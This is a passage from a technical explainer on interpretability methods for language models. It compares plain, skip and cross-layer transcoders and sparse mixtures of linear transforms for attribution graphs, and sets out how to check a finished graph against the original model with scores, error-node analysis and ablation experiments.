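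The rule also fits the exception on GPT-2. When very few features are active, a plain transcoder leaves a large new error at every layer, so a skip connection has much more error to remove. The rule alone doesn't explain the Llama result, because we would also need to know how the three quantities compare in each model.

The graph with the lower replacement score could also be the more accurate one. The error vector at layer 1 is a real part of the original MLP's output, and it is part of the input to the MLP at layer 2. If the original MLP at layer 2 contains a linear part that responds to the error, the skip graph correctly traces 1 unit back to it, and the plain graph wrongly attributes 3.5 units to F1 alone. The replacement score doesn't show whether the MLP contains such a part, but removing the layer 1 error vector from the residual stream and rerunning the original MLP at layer 2 would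 test this directly. If the skip graph is right, the MLP's output will fall by 1 unit.

### What the reader sees in the graph

A graph built from skip transcoders looks the same as any other. In the description of circuit-tracer by Hanna and colleagues, the nodes are inputs, features, errors and output tokens, and there is no separate kind of node for a skip. The skip shows up in the edge weights instead. For two features at the same token position with one MLP layer between them, and with normalisation frozen as before, the edge becomes

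A(s→t) = aₛ × (dₛ + W_skip dₛ) · eₜ

The first term is the ordinary route along the residual stream, and the second passes through the skip connection of the layer in between. The graph shows only their sum. With n layers in between, the edge combines 2ⁿ routes, because each route either passes through a given layer's skip or bypasses it. For 10 layers, that is 1,024 routes, not counting any that pass through attention.

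The features at the layers in between become weaker because less of the MLP's output is left for them to reconstruct. In the worked example, F2's share of the output's input drops from 35% to 10%. At the default pruning threshold of 80%, F2 would survive in the plain graph but not in the skip graph. Layer 2 would then have no feature nodes, and a reader could easily conclude that the layer did nothing, although its MLP supplies 4 of the 10 units.

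The scores also depend on how the software handles W_skip. Hanna and Ameisen compute each edge by multiplying the source's output vector by the gradient of the target at that location. Hanna and colleagues block gradients through the earlier MLP outputs, so that influence can't flow back through the original nonlinear layer. A skip transcoder needs an exception, because the gradient has to continue through the linear term. The worked example would give very different scores under different treatments:

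- If the gradient flows through the skip, the score is 0.70.
- If the skip's output goes into the error node at layer 2, the score is 0.50.
- If the software drops the skip's output altogether, only 7 of the 10 units have a source. Rescaling them to one gives a score of 0.71, which is higher than the correct value.

The node types that circuit-tracer uses are consistent with the first treatment, but they don't prove it. A practitioner can check by adding up all the edges into one feature before pruning, including edges from error nodes. This sum plus the constant offsets should equal the feature's pre-activation. If it falls short by the skips' contribution, the software is dropping the skip paths. To rule out the second treatment, the practitioner can compare an error node's vector with y − f(x), where f(x) includes the skip term.

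### Whether the linear paths count as explained

A skip transcoder moves part of the computation from labeled features into an unlabeled dense matrix, which is one objection to using it. But attribution graphs already contain many unlabeled linear paths. The residual stream carries vectors forward unchanged, and an attention head with a frozen pattern applies a dense linear map to whatever it moves. Nobody counts these paths as error, so it would be inconsistent to call a path unexplained just because it passes through W_skip.

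In one respect the skip is easier to study than attention. An attention pattern changes with every prompt, while W_skip is the same matrix for all of them, so a researcher only has to analyse it once. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the matrix into simple parts:

W_skip = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the input's component along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and writes the result along uᵢ. It resembles a feature that is always on and can be negative. A researcher could examine the largest parts one by one if a few of the σᵢ are much larger than the rest, but the decomposition is little help if hundreds are of similar size. The SVD also forces the directions to be orthogonal. Directions for real concepts need not be, so even a part with a large σᵢ may mix several concepts.

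Following a single feature is often more practical. Multiplying its decoder direction by W_skip gives the exact vector that the skip writes in response to the feature, and the researcher can then check which later features and output tokens that vector promotes. The same calculation can split an important edge into the part that passes through the residual stream and the part that passes through the skip.

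There is still a good reason to treat the skip differently from the residual stream. The residual stream only carries information, whereas an MLP layer transforms it, and a transcoder is meant to explain that transformation. If a layer linearly maps a direction for Texas to one for Austin, a plain transcoder might represent this step with a feature that has an understandable label. A skip transcoder would show only a stronger edge from the Texas feature to the answer. The path counts as fully explained in both graphs, but the skip graph no longer shows where the model retrieved the capital.

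If the linear part mostly rescales directions or carries them forward, hiding it makes the graph easier to read and loses very little. If it does work that a reader would want to see, the shorter graph is less informative. Measuring how much of each of the strongest edges passes through the skip connection takes little work and helps show which is happening on a given prompt.

### The Gemma 3 transcoders and a test on neurons

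*Gemma Scope 2* includes transcoders with and without a linear skip connection for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and both kinds of CLT for the two smallest models. McDougall and colleagues list the skip as one setting in a sweep, alongside dictionary size and L0, and don't give a separate reason for publishing the versions without it. The release contains pairs with the same model, layer, dictionary size and target L0, so the two kinds can be compared fairly.

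McDougall and colleagues compared attribution graphs for one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", on the 1B chat model. They ranked the features by influence and counted how many it took to reach a given fraction of the total influence. The skip versions needed fewer features, for both PLTs and CLTs. The team recommends the skip transcoders for circuit work.

This finding is compatible with the GPT-2 result because it concerns how concentrated the influence is, not how much of it comes from error nodes. In the worked example, adding the skip lowers F1's influence from 0.55 to 0.40 and F2's from 0.35 to 0.10. The replacement score falls, but F1's share of the features' total influence rises from 61% to 80%. A graph is easier to read when fewer nodes account for the same fraction of influence, but the comparison covers only one prompt and doesn't show whether the skip graphs contain more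 error.

The neuron experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski from the first section gives another reason not to rely on FVU. They built a replacement model for Gemma 3 4B from the MLP neurons themselves, keeping only the most active ones on each token. Without training, this did very badly, with an FVU above 1. They then applied a linear map to the pruned output and trained it to improve both FVU and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. This repaired the predictions, but FVU remained high. Adding a skip from the layer's input or an extra linear term for each neuron reduced FVU further, but neither improved the KL divergence.

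At least some of what a skip reconstructs therefore seems to have no effect on the model's predictions. The training objective included KL divergence, so the skip was trained partly to improve those predictions. The result may not fully apply to transcoders, because pruned neurons leave out different parts of the MLP output than sparse features do, and because KL divergence is a different measure from the replacement score. Even so, it matches the pattern in the GPT-2 experiment, where a skip improved the fit to the MLP output but not the more important measure.

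Anyone who uses the Gemma 3 transcoders should check whether theirs have a skip connection. On Neuronpedia, the features for layer 26 of the 4B chat model come from a version with "affine" in its name, which means that it has a skip. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the PyPI page for a version of circuit-tracer, lists Gemma 3 PLTs as supported, but the set in its example has no "affine" in its name. The two kinds are separately trained dictionaries, so feature 500 in one is unrelated to feature 500 in the other. If someone applied labels from one kind to a graph made with the other, the graph would look normal but its labels would be wrong throughout.

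### Making the choice

For a new model, it is best to train a plain and a skip PLT at the same L0, prune their graphs to the same number of nodes and compare replacement scores on the same prompts. Testing only a few layers is not enough, even for a first look, because the damage comes from errors passing between layers. For Gemma 3, the matched pairs already exist, so only the graphs need to be generated.

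If there is only enough compute for one set, I would lean towards plain transcoders at ordinary sparsity levels.

The gain from a skip is uncertain there, and a plain transcoder represents each layer's computation as features. A skip makes more sense when L0 has to be very low, where it helped even on GPT-2, or when the model is Llama 3.2 1B, where it helped overall. The skip's lower FVU is not a reason to choose it in either case.

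## Cross-layer features and other alternatives to a dense skip

A dense skip connection carries a layer's whole input forward, including the errors of earlier layers, through a matrix without labels. Other designs also give information a simple route to later layers, but keep that influence in units a person can read. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is the best tested of them. Its prediction for the MLP output at layer l is

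ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗ zₖ, summed over all layers k ≤ l

Here zₖ lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and Dₖₗ holds the directions they write at layer l. These decoders multiply only feature activations, so an earlier error can change how strongly a feature activates, but it can't pass directly through the transcoder as it does through a skip.

### How one feature replaces a chain

PLT graphs often contain the same concept at layer after layer. This is likely because the residual stream grows. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models its length increases exponentially with depth, and components divide their input by that length. Suppose the vector for Copenhagen has length 1 in a residual stream of length 10. If the stream grows to length 20, the vector's share falls from 10% to 5%, so later MLP layers have to write it again to keep it large enough for other components to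 use. A PLT needs a new Copenhagen feature at each of those layers, while a CLT needs only one early feature with a decoder vector for each layer. In the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", this reduced a seven-step Copenhagen path to features at the first layer.

McDougall and colleagues found the same redundancy when they built starting weights for multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones. Simply joining the dictionaries produced features at different layers for roughly the same concept, so they had to go through the layers in order and, for each feature they kept, exclude the most similar features in later layers.

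Merging a chain of features into one cross-layer feature also makes gaps less likely. If each layer's transcoder has a 95% chance of containing the right Copenhagen feature, a seven-feature chain is complete only about 70% of the time. Where a feature is missing, a reader tracing the chain reaches an error node instead.

But the PLT graph for this prompt contained more than repetition. The Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this, so it is misleading if the original model also works this way.

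### Why the replacement score gains so much

For their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with a set of PLTs that had the same total of 10 million features. The path lengths below come from the Copenhagen prompt, and the scores come from the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone".

| Measure | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from tokens to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
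| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Chance of meeting an error node at each backward step | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Average steps before the backward walk ends | 1.95 | 2.86 |

The last two rows follow from the relation given earlier, completeness = 1 − (error share / average number of steps). They show why replacement differs much more than completeness between the CLT and the PLTs. A single step back from a node is almost as likely to end in error with the CLT as with the PLTs, but the PLT walk takes more steps, so it has more chances to reach an error node.

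If the PLTs kept their 22% error chance but had the CLT's shorter walk, their replacement score would be 1 − 0.22 × 1.95, or about 0.57. Shorter paths therefore account for roughly 0.20 of the 0.24 gap, and smaller errors at each step account for the other 0.04.

These are single prompts, but CLTs also scored higher on average over 260 prompts. Switching from PLTs to CLTs helped more than enlarging the dictionary did. How much this advantage matters depends on whether the original model also takes the shorter paths. If it takes the extra steps instead, much of the CLT's higher score comes from leaving them out.

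### What the extra decoders cost

A PLT feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, while a CLT feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so the average CLT feature has nine decoder vectors. With the same number of features, the CLT in the table has about five times as many weights as the PLTs.

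The number of decoder matrices in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grows with the square of the number of layers. The CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base have 666 decoder matrices and, at that model's width of 4,096, about 94 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the model itself. The resources required kept the researchers from training larger ones.

A comparison at equal feature count therefore favours the CLT. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the designs at equal training compute, and CLTs did better on some metrics and about as well on others. Each CLT feature takes more compute to train, but a CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. Lindsey and colleagues matched the number of weights on GPT-2 by giving the CLTs 32,768 features per layer and the PLTs 131,072. The CLTs still had higher replacement scores at most sparsity levels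 of interest, so the number of weights doesn't fully explain their advantage.

The absolute amount of compute needed to train a CLT ranges from modest to considerable. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. For the 9B model, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, they estimate 3,844 hours. Memory and communication can be harder to manage than computation. A CLT needs every layer at once, and training one in the Anthropic team's setup multiplied network bandwidth use by the number of layers in the model.

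*CLT-Forge*, released in March 2026, made CLT training feasible for an academic group. Its developers trained a CLT with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, about 20 billion weights in total, in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations from about 20 terabytes to around 4. The replacement scores match those of earlier CLTs. The developers compared their CLTs only with other CLTs, so the work reproduces the method but doesn't test its advantage over PLTs. They also tried to train directly for a higher replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

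The advantage may also be smaller outside language models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared CLTs with PLTs on the image model ViT-B/32. CLTs matched or slightly beat PLTs when they replaced MLP outputs only at the token that summarises the image, and the two were about equal when they replaced outputs at every token. The experiment measured how well the model still classified images, so it doesn't show whether CLTs shorten the paths in an image model's graph.

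### Why skips are not a cheap substitute

Skip connections give each PLT feature effective decoders at later layers, so a PLT with skips acts like a CLT with far fewer weights. Ameisen and colleagues thought that linear maps shared by all features might capture most of a CLT's benefit, but the skip PLTs that Lindsey and colleagues trained still did worse than CLTs.

Errors that pass through the skip are one probable cause, and another may be that all features share the same maps. A CLT can strengthen the concept of Copenhagen at layer 3 and let a different concept fade, because each feature has its own decoder for that layer. In a skip PLT for GPT-2, 131,072 features per layer share a space of 768 dimensions, so their directions overlap, and a matrix that strengthens one direction also strengthens part of many others. Testing a design that applies the shared maps only to feature outputs would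 show which cause matters more, because errors could no longer pass through.

Lindsey and colleagues leave open what cross-layer decoders correspond to in the original model. The decoders may capture the linear part of each MLP layer as it passes earlier features along, but if so, skip connections should have worked better than they did.

An incremental CLT saves weights by giving each feature one encoder and one decoder per layer, as in a set of PLTs, and adding up the feature's activations over the layers. If feature 7 has activations of 2, 0 and 1 at the first three layers, the transcoder writes 2 times that feature's decoder direction at layer 2 and 3 times its decoder direction at layer 3. Information from the first layer therefore reaches all later ones, and because the transcoder keeps a running sum, it takes about as much compute as a PLT.

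The saving makes features harder to interpret, because feature 7 at layer 1 and feature 7 at layer 3 can respond to different things but must write the same directions from layer 3 onwards.

On GPT-2, incremental CLTs did about as well as PLTs with the same number of weights, and about as well as full CLTs when a skip was added. Lindsey and colleagues had not worked out why. The skip passes errors on here too, so this drawback can't always outweigh a skip's benefits. An incremental CLT with a skip is the most promising option for someone without the compute for a full CLT, though the evidence comes from one small model.

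### How a short graph can leave out real steps

The most serious objection to CLTs is that training rewards them for jumping over steps that the model really takes. Critics demonstrated this on a tiny network whose weights they had set by hand, so that they knew exactly how it worked. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first of two MLP layers has four neurons:

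e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1; otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Its output is 1 only if both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream, so the values don't overlap.

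The critics then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly but never activated a second-layer feature. It had learned a lookup table of eight first-layer features. Four detect the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and the other four detect a false XOR and cancel the corresponding outputs.

For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, the real network sets e and g to 1, and its second layer combines them to give i = 1. In the CLT, a single feature detects the whole combination and writes e, g and i directly. The resulting graph has no error nodes and a perfect replacement score, but its path to the answer bypasses e and g. If the second layer is prevented from reading e and g, the real network's output drops to 0, whereas the CLT graph implies it would stay at 1.

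PLTs trained on the same network learned the correct two-step circuit. A PLT could still learn a shortcut, because the original inputs remain in the residual stream, where a second-layer feature could read them directly. But it would need four such features to do what one feature can do by reading e, f, g and h, so sparsity favours the correct circuit here.

#### Why the penalty favours shortcuts

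The sparsity penalty grows with the number of active features but hardly at all with extra decoders per feature. Under the tanh penalty from the section on sparsity, a feature with c × ‖d‖ × a = 3 adds 0.995λ to the loss. If it also writes vectors of the same length to three more layers, its combined decoder norm doubles, because the norm grows with the square root of the number of layers. Its penalty rises to almost exactly λ, so the three extra layers add about 0.005λ in total. Three separate features of the same strength would add nearly 3λ.

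With TopK, extra decoders don't count toward the limit on active features. The pooled version ranks features by their combined decoder norm, which favors early-layer features because they write to more layers.

Dictionary size limits how much a CLT can memorise in this way, so it can't cover everything a language model computes. If the toy problem had ten XOR pairs instead of two, the real circuit would need 21 neurons, but a lookup table would need a feature for each of 1,024 true combinations. Shortcuts should be most common for computations with few input combinations, or for text so frequent that the CLT learns features specific to it.

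#### Evidence from language models

The critics looked for two signs of this in real models. On GPT-2 small, they trained a CLT and PLTs with 10,000 features per layer and roughly 12 to 15 active. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the CLT features' contribution came from the first two layers, while the PLT features' contribution built up steadily with depth.

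Both results fit the objection, but they would also appear if the CLT were correctly merging each chain of repeated features into its first feature. The Gemma comparison also used dictionaries from two separate releases. The pattern is not universal, since the pooled TopK CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained has the most active features in its middle layers, although its early layers also get more active features than their reconstruction error would justify.

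A case study on the MIT software licence is more informative because it concerns a particular intermediate feature. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this prediction. One group promotes forms of "sell", and the other activates on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The CLT graph has no equivalent of the verb group. Its "sell" features connect mostly to features in the first two layers, many of which only identify tokens.

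A reader would conclude from the PLT graph that the model applies general grammar and adds a small memorised correction, while the CLT graph makes it look as if the model recites the licence from memory.

The verb features seem to be real. They activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence text the critics had made up. This is good evidence that the model can use such a feature, but weaker evidence that the PLT graph is right about the MIT licence, since nobody knows the true circuit and the model may also have a direct memorised route.

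#### Replies to the objection

One reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a test of the toy network on values other than +1 and −1. The real network behaves oddly on such values. With a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, it outputs 2 even though the second XOR is false. There is no particular reason to expect a lookup table fitted to 16 binary inputs to reproduce that. The critics agreed that the test was worthwhile, but replied that two circuits can give the same output on every input and still work differently, just as repeated addition and long multiplication reach the same product by different steps.

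Another reader thought the licence example might only show that this CLT had missed one feature. The critics replied that they expect such gaps to be systematic because the penalty encourages them. One example isn't enough to tell whether they are, and the critics acknowledged that they needed more.

The simplest remedy they suggested is to add up the decoder norms of the separate layers instead of taking one combined norm, so that a feature writing to four layers is penalized as much as four features. Someone who tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers. This is probably because tanh already gives a strong feature almost the maximum penalty, so a larger norm barely increases it. Each layer's norm would need its own tanh for the extra decoders to raise the penalty noticeably.

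Another remedy is to let each feature write to only a few layers. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to 390. A feature could still skip steps inside its window, but it could no longer write directly from the first layer to the last. Training would also take much less compute, which is reason enough to try it.

Until someone tests these remedies properly, a PLT graph of the same prompt is a useful check on a CLT graph. Where the PLT graph has a chain of near-identical features, the CLT has probably just merged them. A distinct intermediate concept that appears only in the PLT graph needs a perturbation test on the original model.

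### Switching small linear maps on and off

In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, took a different approach. They replaced the MLP layer with a large set of linear maps, or transforms, of which only a few are active on any token:

ŷ = Σ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) × UₜVₜx

The first factor is a gate that works like a transcoder feature, with an encoder direction eₜ, an offset bₜ and an activation function φ. When the gate opens, the transform applies the matrix UₜVₜ to the input, so the direction it writes depends on the input, whereas a feature always writes the same direction. A skip connection is like a single transform that is always on.

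Suppose a model looks up capitals by applying one linear map to the vector for a state or country. A transcoder might need a separate feature for each pair, such as Texas and Austin or France and Paris, while a single "capital of" transform could handle them all. The researchers had in mind the real case of two-digit addition, which transcoders had broken into highly specific features such as "6 + 9 ends in 5".

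To keep the number of weights manageable, each matrix has a low rank, so it passes on only a limited number of independent directions. The best mixture for Claude 3.5 Haiku had N transforms of rank 512, 2N of rank 256, and so on down to 16N of rank 32, so each rank accounted for a fifth of the weights.

On a middle layer of Haiku, these mixtures had much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same L0 and number of weights. The smallest mixtures beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. Transcoders also appeared to stop improving at large sizes, though the researchers say poor tuning could explain this. In the 18-layer model, the mixtures responded to tiny changes in the input more like the original MLP, which makes sense because their response isn't limited to one direction per active unit.

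At equal L0, though, transforms can be harder to interpret than features, because an active feature contributes one direction while an active transform of rank 512 can contribute up to 512. The published results also don't include a replacement score. Like a skip, a transform acts on the whole input, including any errors in it, so the lower reconstruction error may not lead to a lower error share in a graph.

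Such a graph needs nodes other than the transforms, because a transform has no fixed output direction to label. The researchers use features of sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, and mark each edge with the transforms that carried it. A transform plays much the same role as an attention head, and the reader has to find out when it is active and what it does.

Working out when a high-rank transform is active is no harder than with transcoder features. One is active on full stops and another on Spanish text. Working out what a transform does is harder. Listing the pairs of features it connects most strongly gave confusing results, probably because many of those pairs never occur together in real text. Within individual attribution graphs, some transforms performed recognisable computations. Others were active on words like "is" or "Assistant" for no clear reason, and a "France"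 transform linked a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, which adds nothing to what the nodes already show.

### Limiting the number of connections

L0 limits the number of nodes in a graph, but no design so far limits the number of edges. A typical feature receives small inputs from many earlier features, and these can add up to a large effect. A preliminary experiment on Pythia-70m, a six-layer model, trained CLTs with a penalty on connections as well as a limit on active features.

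On the direct route along the residual stream, the edge from a feature s to a later feature t is the activation of s times a fixed weight. The experiment multiplied each of these weights by a learned switch:

input to t = Σ mₜₛ wₜₛ aₛ

Here wₜₛ is the weight, aₛ is the activation of s, and mₜₛ is a switch that is either 0 or 1. The penalty pushes the switches towards 0, and C is the number that remain at 1 for a typical feature. Each switch applies to all prompts, so two features are either always connected or never, whereas pruning selects edges for one prompt.

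The reader therefore interprets a permanent list of inputs for each feature instead of a new set of edges for each prompt. In principle this gives a wiring diagram of the whole model, apart from its attention patterns, which the experiment copied from the original. But the lists were long. In a run with C at about 100, a feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169 inputs. Many looked sensible, but the researcher expected a clear gain in readability only below about 20.

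Reconstruction error rose as C fell. Even with every switch on, it was higher than an ordinary CLT's, because this version has no error nodes to correct each layer, so mistakes accumulate. Many features were dead, which made the baseline poor and the results hard to judge. Memory is also an obstacle, because with 32,768 features per layer there are more than a billion switches between just two layers.

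Larger dictionaries may also make it harder to keep each feature's list of connections short. If a dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals in general, a later feature that responds to any animal needs a connection to each of them, and a low C would cut off real inputs.

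## Checking a finished graph against the model

The error nodes guarantee that an attribution graph reproduces the model's output on its own prompt, so that match doesn't establish whether the graph is right. A practitioner can get better evidence from the graph's scores and error nodes, then from experiments on the original model, and finally from a second graph made with a different transcoder. Each check takes more work than the one before, and a bad result early on can make the later ones unnecessary.

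### Scores before and after pruning

The first things to record are L0, both per layer and over all layers, and the replacement and completeness scores before and after pruning, with pruned nodes counted as error. Different problems leave different patterns:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Low replacement score before pruning | The transcoders miss much of the computation | Find a better transcoder |
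| Large drop in both scores after pruning | Many small nodes share the influence | Keep more nodes |
| High completeness but low replacement | Small errors at each of many steps | Rely on single steps, not the whole chain |
| High scores but far too many nodes | L0 is too high | Prune more, or train a sparser transcoder |

What counts as a low score depends on the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski generated up to 200 graphs for each of nine sets of open transcoders. The median replacement score was 0.62 for Gemma 3 1B, 0.56 for the 4B, 0.50 for the 12B and 0.49 for the 27B, and 0.40 for Qwen 3 14B. A score of 0.50 would therefore be low for Gemma 3 1B but typical for the 12B. The most useful baseline is a few dozen graphs of ordinary prompts made with the same transcoders. A prompt that scores far below this baseline is probably unlike the text the transcoders were trained on, as with the scrambled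 password request in the first section.

### Features that depend on error nodes

Two graphs with an error share of 0.4 can differ a lot in how useful they are. If most of the error goes straight to the output, the paths through features may be intact but account for less of the answer. If it goes to a feature halfway along the main path, a reader can see what that feature affects but not what activated it. To tell these cases apart, a practitioner can rank the error nodes by influence, note their layers and token positions, and list how much of each important feature's input comes from them.

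These shares use absolute values, so the signed contributions need checking too. In the earlier example of inputs that cancel (+10, −9 and +1 from an error node), the error had only 1/20 of the influence. If the target is a feature with a threshold of 1.5, it would be inactive without that error, and everything the graph shows downstream of that feature depends on something the transcoder missed.

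Mazur and colleagues point out that folding the decoder's constant offset into the error node would not change any feature's total input. They keep the offset separate so that the error node contains only what the transcoder failed to capture. A practitioner should check how the software handles the offset before blaming the transcoder for a large error node.

### What the error contains

Most research on this question concerns sparse autoencoders. In early work, now mainly of historical interest, Engels and colleagues (2024) found that a linear function of the input could predict only about half of an autoencoder's error. They hypothesized that the predictable half contained features the autoencoder had not yet learned, and that the autoencoder itself introduced the rest.

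The same regression estimates how much of a plain transcoder's error a skip connection could remove without changing any feature, because a skip connection is a linear function of the input. For a fully trained skip transcoder, almost none of the error should be predictable from the input by this regression, since training would already have added any remaining linear part to the skip connection.

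A later exploratory project studied what errors do in Gemma 2 2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which need a plural verb next. The researchers replaced the autoencoder errors at the last word with their averages in all but the last two layers. The model then kept only 13% of its preference for the correct verb. When they also restored about 25 features in layer 18 or 19 to their original values, the model regained roughly 75–85% of that preference.

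The errors in earlier layers therefore seem to carry information that the model needs to compute those later features. They might contain features that the autoencoders never learned, or intermediate results that the model spreads over several layers. A less interesting explanation is that removing the errors produces unnatural activations that later layers can't process. That is harder to reconcile with the project's other finding that changing the errors alone could push the model towards the other verb.

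These were errors in reconstructing the whole residual stream. Removing the errors for MLP and attention outputs did much less damage. A transcoder's error nodes cover only MLP outputs, so they may matter less than this experiment suggests. There is still no reliable way to tell what a particular error node contains.

### Removing a feature from the original model

The next check is to change a feature in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. Setting its activation to zero is called ablation. Ameisen and colleagues do this with a method they call constrained patching:

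1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and MLP outputs.
2. Choose a range of layers and subtract the feature's contribution from the recorded MLP outputs in that range.
3. Hold those outputs and the attention patterns fixed, and let the later MLP layers respond normally.
4. Compare the changes in later features and in the output with what the graph implies.

Subtracting a CLT feature's decoder vector at each layer as the model runs could count its effect twice. For example, if the feature writes to layers 2 and 3, the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3 in the original model.

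#### Why direct edges pass almost automatically

In the first section's worked example, a feature with activation 2 and decoder direction (1.25, 0.5) contributes 4.5 to a later feature with encoder direction (1, 2). Ablating the first feature removes (2.5, 1) from the residual stream. The later feature's input then falls by 2.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.5, which matches the contribution in the graph.

This agreement shows very little, because the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. A feature with a meaningless decoder direction would also pass the test. Ameisen and colleagues note that the experiment is guaranteed to confirm the edge when attention is frozen and the patched range ends at the target feature's layer.

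If the graph contains a path from A to B to C to the output, ablating A reduces B almost automatically, so the effects on C and the output are more informative. They change as expected only if the original model responds to B as the graph implies. For this test, the patched range has to end before B's layer, because otherwise the fixed MLP outputs overwrite the change that B would have caused. Ending the range early makes it harder to measure a CLT feature's whole effect, since the feature also writes to later layers.

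Confirming many edges therefore doesn't show that a graph includes all the strong effects. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports 36,000 interventions on autoencoder features, in which edge weights agreed substantially with observed effects. But it tested only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, so it couldn't detect strong effects missing from the graphs.

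#### How well graphs predict the effects

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, patching the feature's own layer and the next two. They compared each feature's influence on each later feature with the relative change in the later feature's activation. The average Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

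This is good evidence that influence picks out the features worth testing, but weaker evidence for any particular path. The comparison ignores signs, so it can't show whether one feature increases or decreases another's activation, and a ranking can be right even if the sizes are wrong. The pairs also include direct edges, which probably raises the correlation.

A broader experiment compared the effects of the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, which the graph describes, at each later layer. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. At a similarity of 0.8, even a perfectly scaled prediction would have an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at that layer comes from the direction of the predicted effect rather than its size.

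The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and the sizes could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, because the local replacement model can't rescale a residual stream that has grown. PLTs and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. The PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after the change, but errors in the largest PLT model then accumulated slightly faster. Practitioners still need to test long paths directly with either design.

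#### When the set of active features changes

A graph contains only the features that were active on the original prompt, but an ablation can activate others. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this in TopK autoencoders on neighbouring layers of two small Pythia models. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. When it did, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. With ReLU they accounted for only 5%, because a ReLU feature's activation rises from zero when it switches on instead of jumping to a cutoff. JumpReLU features also jump, so they probably behave more like TopK.

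Reducing a feature by a tenth changed the active set in only 19–25% of cases, so a small reduction is a fairer test of the graph's edges than a full ablation. A full ablation shows what the model does without the feature.

Li also tried recalculating the active set after each predicted change. For one pair of autoencoders on Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121. But predictions of the model's output on verb agreement got worse, because the features that switched on or off added up to a larger change than the one in the model itself. Since the reconstruction and its error always sum to the true activation, the error must have changed too and cancelled part of the features' change. An attribution graph holds its error nodes fixed, so it leaves out this change in the error.

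#### Making the test hard to pass

Setting a feature to zero often has little effect on the output, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set features to the negative of their original value, and sometimes go further. In one acronym example, inhibiting the "say _A" feature had a minor effect at a strength of −1 but a visible one at −5. They also typically try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. There are good reasons for both choices, such as several features doing the same job, but a researcher who can vary both the strength and the layers will usually find some effect.

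A stricter test fixes both in advance and applies the same intervention to control features that are equally active but have little influence in the graph. It should also include a prediction about what won't change. For example, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 had separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98 instead of 95. General damage to the model would not produce that pattern. However, while the 8 in 98 is what adding 9 to itself would suggest, suppressing the 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that adding 6 to itself would suggest.

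Removing one group of features at a time can also hide a backup. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 87 transcoder features related to addition in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| 63 that closely match known addition neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 | No noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

They interpret the 24 features as artifacts of incomplete training. However, removing those features along with the first 63 caused a further drop of 45 percentage points, which is hard to explain if the 24 do nothing. They may matter only when the first 63 are missing. A feature that seems to do nothing when ablated alone could therefore still be part of the mechanism.

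### Tracing the prompt again

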